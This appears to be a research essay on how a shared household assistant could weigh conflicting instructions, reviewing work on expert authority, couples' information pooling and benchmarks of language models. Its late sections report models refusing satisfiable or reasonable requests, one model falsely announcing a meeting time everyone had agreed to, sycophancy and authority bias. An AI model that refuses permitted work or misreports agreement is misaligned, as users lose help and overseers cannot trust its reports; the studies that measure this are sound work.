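Pivato and Tchouante call this problem complementary ignorance and show that the restricted principle is open to it. They solve it by treating the two tasks separately. They argue that what a group should believe is a question about evidence and how much each person's welfare should count is a question of ethics, so there is no reason to answer both with one theorem. They derive the weighted sum of utilities from agreement about events that work almost like a roulette wheel, in that people with very different beliefs still give them nearly the same probabilities. This does not restrict how the group forms its other beliefs. A household assistant can therefore use log-odds weights for the pipe and Harsanyi's sum for the temperature.

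### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Carla may still ask why Ben's view of the pipe should prevail over hers. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "Ben knows best" to "Ben is in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than a patient about the patient's illness, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

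Estlund's argument depends on what other people can be expected to accept. Carla may be wrong to doubt that Ben knows about pipes, but her doubt isn't unreasonable, and anyone who wants to overrule her needs a justification that reasonable people in her position could accept. Estlund doesn't give every objector a veto. An objection that comes from a wish to dominate others doesn't count, for example, but an honest mistake doesn't disqualify anyone.

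This doesn't rule out competence weights, because Estlund also thinks that accuracy is part of what gives a procedure its authority. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a country could replace elections with coin tosses. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right answer and reasonable people can see that they do. Similarly, Carla has a reason to accept extra weight for Ben on plumbing if the assistant can show her how often each of them has been right. How warm the flat should be has no right answer, so taking turns would be as good as any vote.

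The rule that shifts weight to the better forecaster makes a larger leap than the expert/boss fallacy, because it gives whoever is right about frost more power over other people's comfort. Its defenders can answer that Alice and Bob chose the rule knowingly, much as a patient consents to an operation. That answer works for people who did agree, but not for Carla if she moved in after the others had set up the assistant, or for anyone whose assistant came with the rule built in.

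Estlund's position looks weakest when someone is in danger or depends on others for care. A sick child can't consent to anyone's authority over her medicine. If Ben is a nurse and Ana refuses to let him decide about doses, the child is the one who suffers. But Estlund's idea of normative consent offers a possible reply. If it would be morally wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal has no effect, and the authority holds as if the person refusing had agreed. He uses the idea to explain why citizens who never consented to a jury system should still respect its verdicts. It seems to fit two adults who share the care of a child at least as well.

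On this view, Ben's authority comes from the child's need, and his knowledge only explains why he should be the one to have it. His authority covers her medicine and ends when she is well. It doesn't extend to Ana's own medicine, where Ben is in the position of a doctor whose patient has said no. Estlund also applies the idea only to authority, not to coercion or other invasive acts. The idea could support an assistant that follows Ben on whether to send a reminder, but an assistant that locks the medicine cabinet against Ana would need further justification.

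Ana may well deny that her refusal is wrong, and the assistant can't settle that argument at two in the morning. It would be better for the adults to decide, before the child gets ill, whose judgment about her medicine the assistant should follow.

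## Experiments on how couples and small groups combine what they know

Several of the rules so far rely on people changing their minds when they hear what someone else knows. For example, Ana should agree to the dose once the assistant tells her that Ben, who gave the last one, thinks enough hours have passed. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly by giving two or three people separate information about a question with a correct answer. The results depend heavily on whether people then decide alone or together.

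### Married couples guessing apart and together

Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a household in *Learning in the Household*. They recruited 400 married couples from low- and middle-income neighbourhoods of Chennai, India, who had been married for about 12 years on average. Each couple played five rounds of a game in which they guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red. The number ranged from 4 to 16, with each equally likely. Players learned about the urn by drawing balls one at a time and putting each back before the next draw. Each set of draws was randomly assigned to contain one, five or nine balls, so one spouse often knew much more than the other.

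The researchers picked one guess per couple at random and paid 210 rupees, minus 30 for every ball the guess was off. The maximum payment was a little over half of an average day's earnings. The spouses split the money equally, whoever had made the guess, so neither could gain by hiding or ignoring information. Guesses made in private after a discussion stayed secret, so neither spouse had to worry about revealing a disagreement.

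Suppose that in one round a husband draws one ball, which is white, and his wife draws nine, of which seven are red. His best guess from his draw alone is that the urn holds 8 red balls. Her best guess from her draws alone is 14, and the best guess from all ten draws is 13. If the urn holds 13 red balls, a guess of 8 earns the couple 60 rupees and a guess of 13 earns 210.

Conlon and colleagues compared four conditions:

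- In the individual condition, each player draws both sets of balls and never talks to the other.
- In the discussion condition, each spouse draws one set and guesses privately. They then talk face to face for as long as they like, enter a joint guess, and each make a final private guess.
- In the third condition, the experimenter also tells each spouse exactly what the other drew before they talk.
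- In the fourth, the experimenter instead passes on the other spouse's first guess and the number of draws behind it.

The researchers measured how much people used each set of draws by calculating how far a guess moved for each extra red ball, after subtracting the white ones. If spouses pooled everything they knew, it would make no difference who had drawn the ball. The table gives the results for private guesses and those from a separate experiment in which 500 adults played the same game with strangers.

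| Who is guessing | Effect of own draws | Effect of partner's draws | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands | 0.54 | 0.29 | 46% |
| Wives | 0.49 | 0.44 | 10% |
| Men with a stranger | 0.57 | 0.25 | 56% |
| Women with a stranger | 0.52 | 0.27 | 48% |

Husbands discounted their wives' information much as men discounted a stranger's. Women also discounted what strangers told them. These three discounts are too large to be due to chance, but the wives' discount of their husbands' information is small enough to be.

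Poor communication doesn't seem to explain why husbands discounted their wives' draws. When the experimenter told husbands exactly what their wives had drawn, they discounted that information by 83 percent, compared with about 60 percent after a discussion alone. (Both figures are above the overall 46 percent because they correct for the order of the rounds.) The difference between 60 and 83 percent could be chance, so relaying the draws may not have made the husbands' private guesses worse, but it clearly didn't improve them. Hearing the wife's guess instead of her draws didn't help either.

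The discount cost the couples money. An extra ball raised the expected earnings from a husband's guess by 85 percent less when his wife drew it than when he drew it himself.

The husbands had no good reason for the discount. Men and women were equally good at the game when they played alone, and the wife did better than the husband in 48 percent of couples. Husbands correctly believed that their wives were as good as they were, but wives wrongly believed that their husbands were better. Women playing with strangers didn't think men were better. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people generally undervalue information they didn't find themselves, as if they owned the information they did find. They also suggest that marriage offsets this for women, perhaps because of a norm that wives defer to their husbands.

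### What changed when couples had to agree

The joint guesses were much better than the husbands' private ones. In their joint guesses, couples gave the husband's and the wife's draws about equal weight. An extra ball drawn by the wife raised the expected earnings from a joint guess almost three times as much as it raised those from her husband's private guess.

Couples still lost some information when they relied only on their own discussion. Their joint guesses responded more to both spouses' draws when the experimenter had told each spouse what the other drew. So relaying evidence helped, provided the couple then had to agree on an answer.

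Equal weights on average don't prove that couples listened to whoever knew more. Husbands and wives were equally likely to get the larger set of draws, so couples who always averaged their first guesses would also show equal weights. In the invented round, those couples would guess 11 instead of 13. An assistant that knows both sets of draws can avoid this error by calculating the 13 and showing the couple how.

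Participants who agreed on an answer also didn't always believe it. Only half repeated the joint guess when they next guessed in private. This is a problem for an assistant that follows the latest instruction. If Ana and Ben agree at eight o'clock to leave the washing machine off, but Ben still trusts his own view more, he can tell the assistant at ten to switch it on and undo the benefit of having asked them both.

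Letting the account owner decide looks even worse, because what the other people know can affect the action only through the owner's private judgment. Conlon and colleagues expect the largest losses where husbands decide alone and wives hold relevant information. They also found that in couples where the husband made more of the household's decisions, his draws counted for more relative to his wife's after an unaided discussion, even in her own private guesses. They found no such pattern when the experimenter had passed on the draws or the first guesses. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a neutral messenger may keep the more powerful person's information from getting extra weight because of who holds it.

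### When couples know who knows more

Mustafi (2024), in *Information Pooling in the Household*, repeated the urn game with 400 married couples in Kolkata and again found that they failed to pool their information. Neither spouse has any reason to be the expert on an urn, so the same couples also priced baskets of products typically bought by either men or women. Each spouse knew more about one kind of basket, and the couples pooled this knowledge successfully. After a discussion, each spouse did as well as the better-informed one.

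Mustafi also let each spouse choose whose information to rely on. Couples chose better for the baskets, where both knew who was better informed, than for the urn, where they didn't. Mustafi concludes that people talk and listen more effectively when they both know who the expert is.

This supports division by topic, at least for topics on which a household has a recognised expert. If everyone knows that Ben does the plumbing, telling Ana "Ben looked at the hose and saw a drip" may be enough to persuade her. But estimating the price of shopping differs from guessing about an urn in other ways, such as being more familiar, so the comparison doesn't prove that known expertise made the difference.

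### When two people beat the better one

Someone who knows a lot may do worse by consulting someone who knows little. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010) measured when this happens. Two people watched two displays, each showing six striped patches for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly more contrast than the rest, and each person privately said which display it was in. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

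The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how quickly their answers improved as the odd patch became easier to see. They then compared the pairs' results with four accounts of what people might do when they disagree:

| What the pair does | Best possible sensitivity of the pair |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | the larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ |
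| Shares how confident each person is | (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 |
| Shares what each person saw and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) |

The third formula comes from treating each person's impression as the true difference in contrast plus random noise. A person's confidence is the size of their impression divided by the typical size of their noise. When two people add their confidence and go with the stronger side, the true signals add up to *s*₁ + *s*₂. Their noise is independent and partly cancels out, so it grows only by a factor of √2.

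The pair therefore does better than its better member only if (*s*_min + *s*_max)/√2 is greater than *s*_max, which means

*s*_min/*s*_max > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

If the weaker person's sensitivity is less than about 41 percent of the stronger person's, the pair would do better to ignore the weaker person, even when both report their confidence accurately.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability did better than their better members, as the confidence-sharing formula predicts. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to one or both people's screens. When both screens had the same amount of noise, the 11 pairs still gained from working together. When only one screen had noise, the pairs showed no reliable gain, and in most cases where the ratio was below 0.4, the pair did worse than its better member.

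Two further experiments tested what pairs need to outperform their better member. In one, partners saw each other's choices and learned the correct answer after every round but couldn't talk, and they did no better than the better member. In the other, partners could talk but never learned the correct answer, and they outperformed the better member. This is encouraging for households, where people often never find out who was right.

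Adolescents can also gain from working in pairs. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, the younger pairs were on average 1.13 times as sensitive as their better member, and the older pairs 1.25 times. The confidence-sharing formula predicts 1.20 and 1.24, given how similar the partners were.

We can apply the formula to the invented household if we assume that people judge hoses and leftovers the way they judge contrast, with noise that follows a bell curve and questions of equal difficulty. Ben's competence of 0.9 on hoses and Carla's 0.6 then give a sensitivity ratio of about 0.2, well below the threshold. On leftover chicken, Ana's 0.8 and Ben's 0.7 give a ratio of about 0.62.

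| | Better person alone | Pair that adds up its confidence | Pair that also accounts for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Carla on the hose | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Ana and Ben on the chicken | 80% | 83% | 84% |

By this calculation, Ben should discuss a hose on equal terms only with someone who is right more than about 70 percent of the time.

The last column shows how an assistant could help. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that people seem to pass on what they saw and how reliable it is as one quantity, which the listener can't separate. When Carla says she is fairly sure, Ben can't tell whether she saw a lot of water or is just easily convinced. An assistant that knows each person's record can multiply their stated confidence by their sensitivity before adding it up. This gives the fourth formula, under which the pair never does worse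 than its better member. Without such records, the assistant can at least ask Carla separately what she saw and how she checked.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Adding up confidence at face value treats two people as equally good judges. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found that people do something similar even when they have good evidence that one of them is the better judge. The participants were 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China, who worked in pairs on a similar visual task 256 times, according to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015). When partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, decided for both.

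The better partner was right in about 70 percent of disagreements but gave way in more than 40 percent. The weaker partner was right in about 30 percent but followed the better one only about half the time. Medical Xpress compares these figures with an ideal in which the better partner gives way 30 percent of the time. That ideal makes sense only if the better partner can tell which disagreements he is wrong about. If he can't, he should never give way, because giving way at random in 40 percent of disagreements would make him right in 54 percent of them instead of 70.

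The results didn't differ significantly between the three countries. The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men how well each was doing, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct decisions. Bahrami, the senior author, suggests that people may want to share the responsibility for mistakes, or to avoid excluding someone. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that people in small groups also tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability. If Carla sounds as sure as Ben because she is matching him, the assistant can learn very little from her confidence.

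The better men in these pairs gave their partners too much weight, whereas the husbands in Chennai gave their wives too little. The weaker men in the pairs also gave their partners too little weight, so the equality bias can produce either error. It moves both people towards an equal say, even when one deserves more. But it can't explain why the husbands discounted the draws of wives who were just as good at the game.

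Two differences between the experiments may explain the rest. Both men in each pair had done the same visual task and had to choose between their two opinions, while the husbands had to use evidence that only their wives had collected. If people undervalue evidence they didn't find themselves, this would affect the husbands more. The men also decided on behalf of the pair, while the husbands discounted their wives' evidence in secret guesses. When the Chennai couples had to enter a joint guess, both spouses' draws counted about equally, as an equality bias would produce. People may therefore favour their own information when they decide alone and give everyone an equal say when they decide together. This explanation fits both sets of results, but it remains a guess because neither experiment varied both conditions.

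Giving both spouses an equal say was right in Chennai, where they were equally able and chance determined who had more information, but it would be wrong for Ben and Carla on plumbing. Bahrami gives the example of people who live together choosing an energy supplier, who probably give each other's views equal weight even if one of them is much better with money.

These results also suggest that publishing people's scores has limited effect. The men in the experiment could see their scores and still shared decisions almost equally, while Mustafi's couples relied on the better-informed spouse without seeing a score. Perhaps people accept a difference in knowledge more easily when they know a familiar reason for it, such as who does the shopping. If so, "Ben replaced this hose last year" may persuade Carla more than "Ben is right 90 percent of the time". If neither persuades her, the assistant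 can still apply log-odds weights to the answers it has collected.

### What only one person knows

A group of three or more people can unanimously choose the wrong option when each person knows a different part of the case for the right one. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between two washing machines. All of them know that the first is cheap and fits in the cupboard. Only Ana knows that the second uses less electricity, only Ben knows that it is easy to repair, and only Carla knows that it is quiet. If every advantage matters equally, each of them counts two advantages for the first machine and one for the second, although together they know of three for the second.

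Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups in this position spend more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one member knows. Ana, Ben and Carla would talk about the price and the cupboard, find that they agree, and buy the first machine.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Groups that shared more information performed better across every kind of task and measure of performance the paper examined. People shared more when the task had a demonstrably correct answer, when the discussion was structured, and when they cooperated. They shared less when different members knew different things, when fewer of them knew the answer at the start, and when they were less alike, even though these tend to be the situations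 where sharing would help most.

An assistant could easily provide the structure. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch reviewed, structure meant telling people to share what they knew, asking them to go through all the information before deciding, or using a format that made sure everyone took part. Before asking which machine people want, the assistant could ask each of them for one thing about each machine that the others may not know.

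A preference for shared information may not be the main problem. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, conclude that groups go wrong because they pool too little information overall. If that is right, the assistant needs to keep asking until nobody has anything to add, but it doesn't need to steer people away from discussing the price of the machine.

People may choose badly even after sharing everything they know. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt first gave each participant part of the information about several job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which a group had shared all of it. Participants hardly ever found the best candidate. Although they had all the facts and no group was pressing them to agree, they judged the new facts in a way that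 suited their first preference. Similarly, the husbands in Chennai learned exactly what their wives had drawn but barely used that information.

In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. Groups did badly when everyone began with the same wrong favourite, and better when members disagreed at the start. If a decision is important and people are likely to know different things, an assistant may therefore have more reason to ask about their evidence when it receives three identical instructions than when the instructions conflict.

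### Asking first, then telling, then deciding together

Together, the experiments suggest that the assistant should first collect everyone's answers separately, asking what people know before asking what they want done. This way, it can learn facts that might never come up in a discussion.

The assistant should then tell everyone what the others reported and how they know it. If the action can wait, it should finally ask for a joint answer. In Chennai, passing on the draws improved the joint guesses but not the husbands' private guesses, so the assistant shouldn't send Ben the evidence and then let him decide alone.

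A joint answer is less useful when one person knows far more than the rest. For the hose, the assistant can combine the reports itself, tell the household that a leak is 80 percent likely, and explain that it gave Ben's report more weight because of his record. People can still correct the facts, but they can't lower the estimate to 50 percent out of politeness to Carla.

Discussion can also backfire when people want different things. In *Coupling Labor Supply Decisions*, Lowe and McKelway (2022) offered Indian couples a ticket that let the wife enrol in a weaving job. They gave the ticket to one spouse at random and varied whether the other spouse heard nothing, received information about it, or received the information and discussed it with their partner. Information alone had no effect and discussion cut enrolment by 40 to 50 percent, although most experts they asked had expected both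 to raise it. The drop came from couples in which the spouse without the ticket was less supportive of women working as weavers. This fits a model in which involving both people gives each a veto.

The Chennai couples split the money equally, so neither partner had a reason to block a good guess. If Carla wants to take a job with night shifts and asks the assistant to set an early alarm, a household discussion could give Ana and Ben a veto over her own decision. The assistant should reserve discussion for questions of fact and decisions that belong to the whole household.

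### How far the laboratory is from a kitchen

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer and the participants had little reason to want a wrong one. At home, people may not agree on which facts matter. In an urn experiment, it is also obvious what counts as evidence and how much each person has, because anybody can count the draws and nine are worth more than one. The evidence behind Carla's feeling that the child looks unwell can't be counted this way.

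The samples are also narrow. Mahmoodi and colleagues tested only men, and each of Bahrami's experiments had 11 to 15 pairs. The Chennai couples were all one man and one woman, and norms about marriage in India may differ from those elsewhere, so the assistant shouldn't assume that husbands in general ignore their wives. Conlon and colleagues call for field experiments with higher stakes. People might listen more carefully when the decision affects a child's medicine, or they might hold their own view more firmly.

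Another difference is that the Chennai couples had set aside two to three hours and could talk about each urn for as long as they liked. A household that had to discuss every load of washing would soon turn the assistant off. The messenger in Chennai was also a person whom both spouses had met and who had no part in running their home. A message from software that Ana set up and pays for may not seem as neutral to Ben and Carla.

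## Tests of AI models given conflicting instructions

A designer can write any of these rules into the instructions, but the assistant's language model may not apply it. Researchers have tested whether models follow a ranking of users, act against their own defaults when someone tells them to, plan around housemates' wishes, and give more weight to people who are usually right.

### Following a ranking of users

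The broadest of these tests is Muses-Bench, a set of invented workplace scenarios on which Yang and colleagues tested 26 models. For conflicting instructions, it uses their weighted sum of users' interests, with the weights set so that the higher-ranking person's instruction always prevails. People state their requests, so the models don't have to infer what people want, unlike the robots in multi-principal assistance games.

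Yang and colleagues gave each simulated person an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. They put everyone's requests into a single user message and marked who was speaking with a phrase, a name and a colon, or tags around the text. The choice of format made little difference in a separate test of access to confidential information.

One test has 304 scenarios in which the model lists the requests it accepts and the ones it refuses. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to new development while an engineer asks to continue and post updates on a personal blog. A request is valid if it fits both the ranking and a stated overall goal. The score is

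*F*₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (all requests accepted + all valid requests).

Suppose five people each make one request, and three of the requests are valid. A model that accepts two valid requests and one invalid one scores 2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67, or 67 on Yang and colleagues' scale.

Another test has 1,298 scenarios in which the model must carry out the requests. The model's instructions are to put the person with more authority first in any conflict and otherwise to satisfy everyone. A program checks simple constraints, such as keeping a report under 100 words. Execution accuracy is the share of constraints that the model meets.

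Gemini-3-Pro did best on both tests, with 97.3 for choosing requests and 93.4 for carrying them out. Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9 for choosing, while the small model Llama-3-8B scored 14.8. Some models were much better at one task than the other. Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 for choosing but 57.9 for carrying out requests. Grok-3-Mini scored 68.2 for choosing and 88.4 for carrying out, so a household assistant with similar scores would often choose the wrong request and carry it out well.

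Models can also lose points by refusing too much. GPT-5.2 scored only 57.1 for choosing, largely because it kept 46 percent of the requests it could have satisfied together. An assistant like this might refuse to set Carla's alarm because Ana had asked for something unrelated.

Nearly every model carried out requests less accurately when they conflicted:

| Model | Execution accuracy, no conflict | Execution accuracy, conflict |
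|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 | 50 |

Conflict may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues also took the top-ranked people's requests from the conflict scenarios and gave them to four models one person at a time. This raised accuracy by 11.0 points for Qwen3-30B and 5.8 for GPT-4o-mini, barely changed it for GPT-5.2, and lowered it by 7.1 for Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Even with one person at a time, GPT-5.2 scored 77.7 on requests from the conflict scenarios and 86.4 on requests from the others. This suggests that some of the conflicting requests were harder to carry out regardless of the conflict.

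Job titles can also interfere with the ranking. In one variation, Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6, but three other models did as well as before. Those three results are encouraging for homes where authority depends on the matter being decided, such as one where Carla, the newest member, has the final say about her own bedroom.

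### When the top-ranked person is wrong

Muses-Bench measures whether an assistant obeys a given ranking of people at work, and a person's rank has nothing to do with how often they are right. An assistant with a perfect score could therefore still flood a kitchen. Suppose Ana has an authority level of 9 and wants to run the washing machine. Ben has a level of 2, but he is the one who knows about hoses, and the chance of a leak is 80 percent. Under the benchmark's rule, the assistant should obey Ana and run the machine.

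Yang and colleagues call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and leave weights that vary with the task to future work. For real use, they want authority to come from an explicit policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and they want users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

Another part of Muses-Bench, on arranging meetings, is closer to a household where people know different things. Each person knows their own calendar, and in 108 of the 216 scenarios the model has to ask about it. GLM-5.3 did best, but its success rate fell from 85.2 percent when people volunteered their availability to 75.0 percent when it had to ask. Llama-3-70B once announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, just after one participant said that time was impossible.

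Keeping track of several people seems to be the main difficulty. The success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 points when a single organiser answered for everyone using the same calendars. But nobody in this test was wrong about their own calendar, so the models never had to decide whom to believe.

An assistant that passes on what people know also has to keep some things private. In the test of access to confidential information, Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but gave authorised people what they asked for only 60.4 percent of the time. A home assistant with these faults might tell Ben about Carla's medical appointment, or refuse to tell him what the thermometer showed.

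Loyalty to one person is a different skill from combining several people's instructions. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that each represented one person, such as a seller, in dealings with an outsider, such as a pushy buyer. Nine models harmed the person they represented in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing that person's reasonable requests. These results are relevant when the assistant negotiates a price with a plumber, but not when Ana and Ben disagree, because the assistant serves them both.

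### Instructions that go against a model's defaults

A model may also have preferences about what to do in a home. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) measures these preferences with a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes. Each scene has a computer-generated image from the robot's viewpoint, a description of the robot's task, and several reasonable actions that serve different values. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman sits crying. The robot could serve safety by cleaning the floor or emotional support by comforting her.

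Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They first let each model choose freely. The models tended to favor safety and fitting in with people's routines, and several gave little priority to privacy. The researchers then told the models which value to put first.

When the requested value matched a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65 to 80 percent of the time. When the two conflicted, it did so 13 to 25 percent of the time. Choosing at random would have succeeded in about 20 percent of the conflicting cases.

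Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly say which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16 to 29 percent of the time. In a shared home, a default this strong acts like an extra vote alongside the residents' own. If Carla asks the robot to put her privacy first and Ana and Ben don't mind, the robot may still enter her room to tidy up.

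The problem seems fixable, at least within the benchmark. Han and colleagues trained one model on part of the dataset, and its success rate on conflicting instructions in new scenes rose from 18 to 78 percent. All ten models were fairly small, so larger ones may follow such instructions better without extra training. Language models wrote both the situations and the people's reactions, so the scenes contain no real disagreements between people.

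### Planning around housemates' wishes

Lee and colleagues studied wishes that people had written down in advance. Their system, MAP, uses three language-model agents. One searches documents listing everyone's preferences and schedules, another breaks each request into smaller searches and checks that nothing is missing, and the third, a planner, resolves conflicts and explains the result. People can then ask questions or request changes.

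Lee and colleagues compared MAP with a single GPT-4 chatbot in three settings: a workplace, a care home, and a shared house where some people want a warm room for studying and others want to save money. Each setting had three invented users, 60 rules about their preferences and schedules, and 12 conflicts. Each system made 45 daily plans, which the researchers compared with their own solutions. The chatbot found only about half of the relevant rules and, in its worst setting, resolved about 30 percent of the conflicts. MAP did much better in all three settings. The chatbot often failed because it had overlooked somebody's wish, and a voting rule cannot correct that omission.

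Twelve people then used MAP to make weekly plans and discussed it in interviews. Ten thought that finding and resolving conflicts was a good job for AI, partly because people find it draining. Seven ran into missed rules, wrongly detected conflicts or inconsistent decisions. One complained, "Sometimes it followed my preferences at the expense of my roommate's," and said that at other times it did the opposite. Participants wanted to see which rules the system had used and which it had missed, and one wanted it to flag preferences it was unsure about.

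The study was small, and each participant planned for imaginary housemates, so nobody had to live with a decision or argue about it. MAP also treats what people write as preferences to satisfy. If Ben's document said that the hose leaks, MAP could not check whether he was right.

Newer models probably have little trouble noticing conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark in which one user's instructions contradict each other, reports that models, especially proprietary ones, detect such contradictions well. It treats detecting a conflict and telling the user about it as separate skills. A household assistant needs both, because if it silently follows one person's instruction, the others have no chance to correct it.

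### Whether models follow the person with the better record

Some recent tests ask models to choose between people who are right more or less often. In the most direct one, *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 scenarios and ran them on 13 models. In the central comparison, two sources disagree about a fact. One was right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records, left everything else the same, and measured how much the model's choices changed. The effect is 100 points for a model that always follows the better source and 0 for one that ignores the records.

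The researchers used separate questions to check whether the model could tell which source had the better record. They also measured how much its choices changed when the same information appeared in a different order.

| Model | Identifies the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of the order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 14 points |
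| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 6 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 1 point |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0 points |

All six models could identify the better source, but some hardly used that knowledge. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but the log-odds rule gives a record of 4 out of 8 a weight of zero and a record of 7 out of 8 odds of 7 to 1. An assistant with no other evidence should therefore always follow the better source. Shrinkage narrows the gap between the two records but leaves the same source ahead. By this standard, only GPT-6 Sol behaved ideally.

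Order had a much larger effect on some other models, at 44 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 39 for InternVL3.5-14B. Putting Ana's message before Ben's in the text that the assistant passes to such a model could alone decide whether the machine runs. The time of an event is a better reason to change an answer, because a hose that was dry at noon may leak by evening. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended almost entirely on when events happened rather than where they appeared in the text.

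The models did better with people who repeat one source, at least when the text included the source of each report. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 6 points, and giving that speaker a separate observation changed them by a further 59. That further change was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. So if the assistant records that Ben and Carla both read the date on the packet, a model may avoid counting their reports as two separate pieces of evidence.

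Better prompts can make a model use records it would otherwise ignore. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. When they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to 64. In the similar Qwen3.6-27B, it rose from 5 to 65, but in a smaller model it stayed below 1 throughout. Even the best prompt left these models well short of 100, so a designer would do better to calculate the log-odds weights in ordinary code and give the model the result.

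### Whether trust stays within a topic

Division by topic requires an assistant to trust Ben about hoses without trusting him about fevers. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how far six models generalize from a person's good record. In an invented village, two people forecast whether the river will rise or fall, and over twenty weeks one is right 18 times and the other 10 times. The model then rates, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim is to be true when one or the other supports it.

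For new river forecasts, the models rated a claim 16 to 41 points higher when the better forecaster made it, which is about right. If a forecast is as likely to be true as false beforehand, the raw records justify ratings of 90 and 50, a gap of 40 points. Adding the ten imaginary answers from the earlier shrinkage example would reduce the gap to 27 points.

But five of the six models also trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on unrelated matters, such as whether goat pens had caused a summer fever. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the difference was as large as it was for the river. Some of this may be sensible, since a careful observer of rivers may be careful about other things. Still, an assistant that reasoned this way could side with Ben on a question about medicine because of his record on plumbing. Showing the model only the records relevant to the question would be safer.

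The models gave weight to the better forecaster's record on natural causes, but the record made almost no difference for claims about spirits. When that forecaster's explanation credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave the same record less weight on natural causes, by about 5 to 18 points.

### Claimed expertise and confident wording

Most households won't have twenty checked answers from each person, so a model may rely on what people say about themselves. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four models multiple-choice questions along with a source's claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models adopted that answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers chose the source's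 more often than the user's.

This tendency is right for a shared assistant, but the models also followed an unsupported claim more often when the user made it than when a neutral third party did. If Ana tells the assistant her own guess and passes on Ben's, it may therefore give hers more weight. The models behaved much the same whether or not they expected the user to see the answer, so pleasing the user doesn't seem to explain the difference.

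On questions where some suggestions were correct and others wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78 percent. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. Prompts that told models to resist the user also made them less responsive to reliable sources, so an assistant that resists pressure from Carla may be equally hard for Ben to correct.

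Language models can defer to a source simply because it is described as credible. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added the same wrong answer to trivia questions, attributing it either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, the verified-source label overturned 45 to 88 percent of answers that had been right. It had a larger effect than the user's claim in most models, but OLMo-2 responded similarly to both, and neither made Gemini-3.1-Pro more likely to give the wrong answer. A household assistant could thus favor someone who writes "the manual says" over the person who looked at the hose, whether or not the manual contains the claim.

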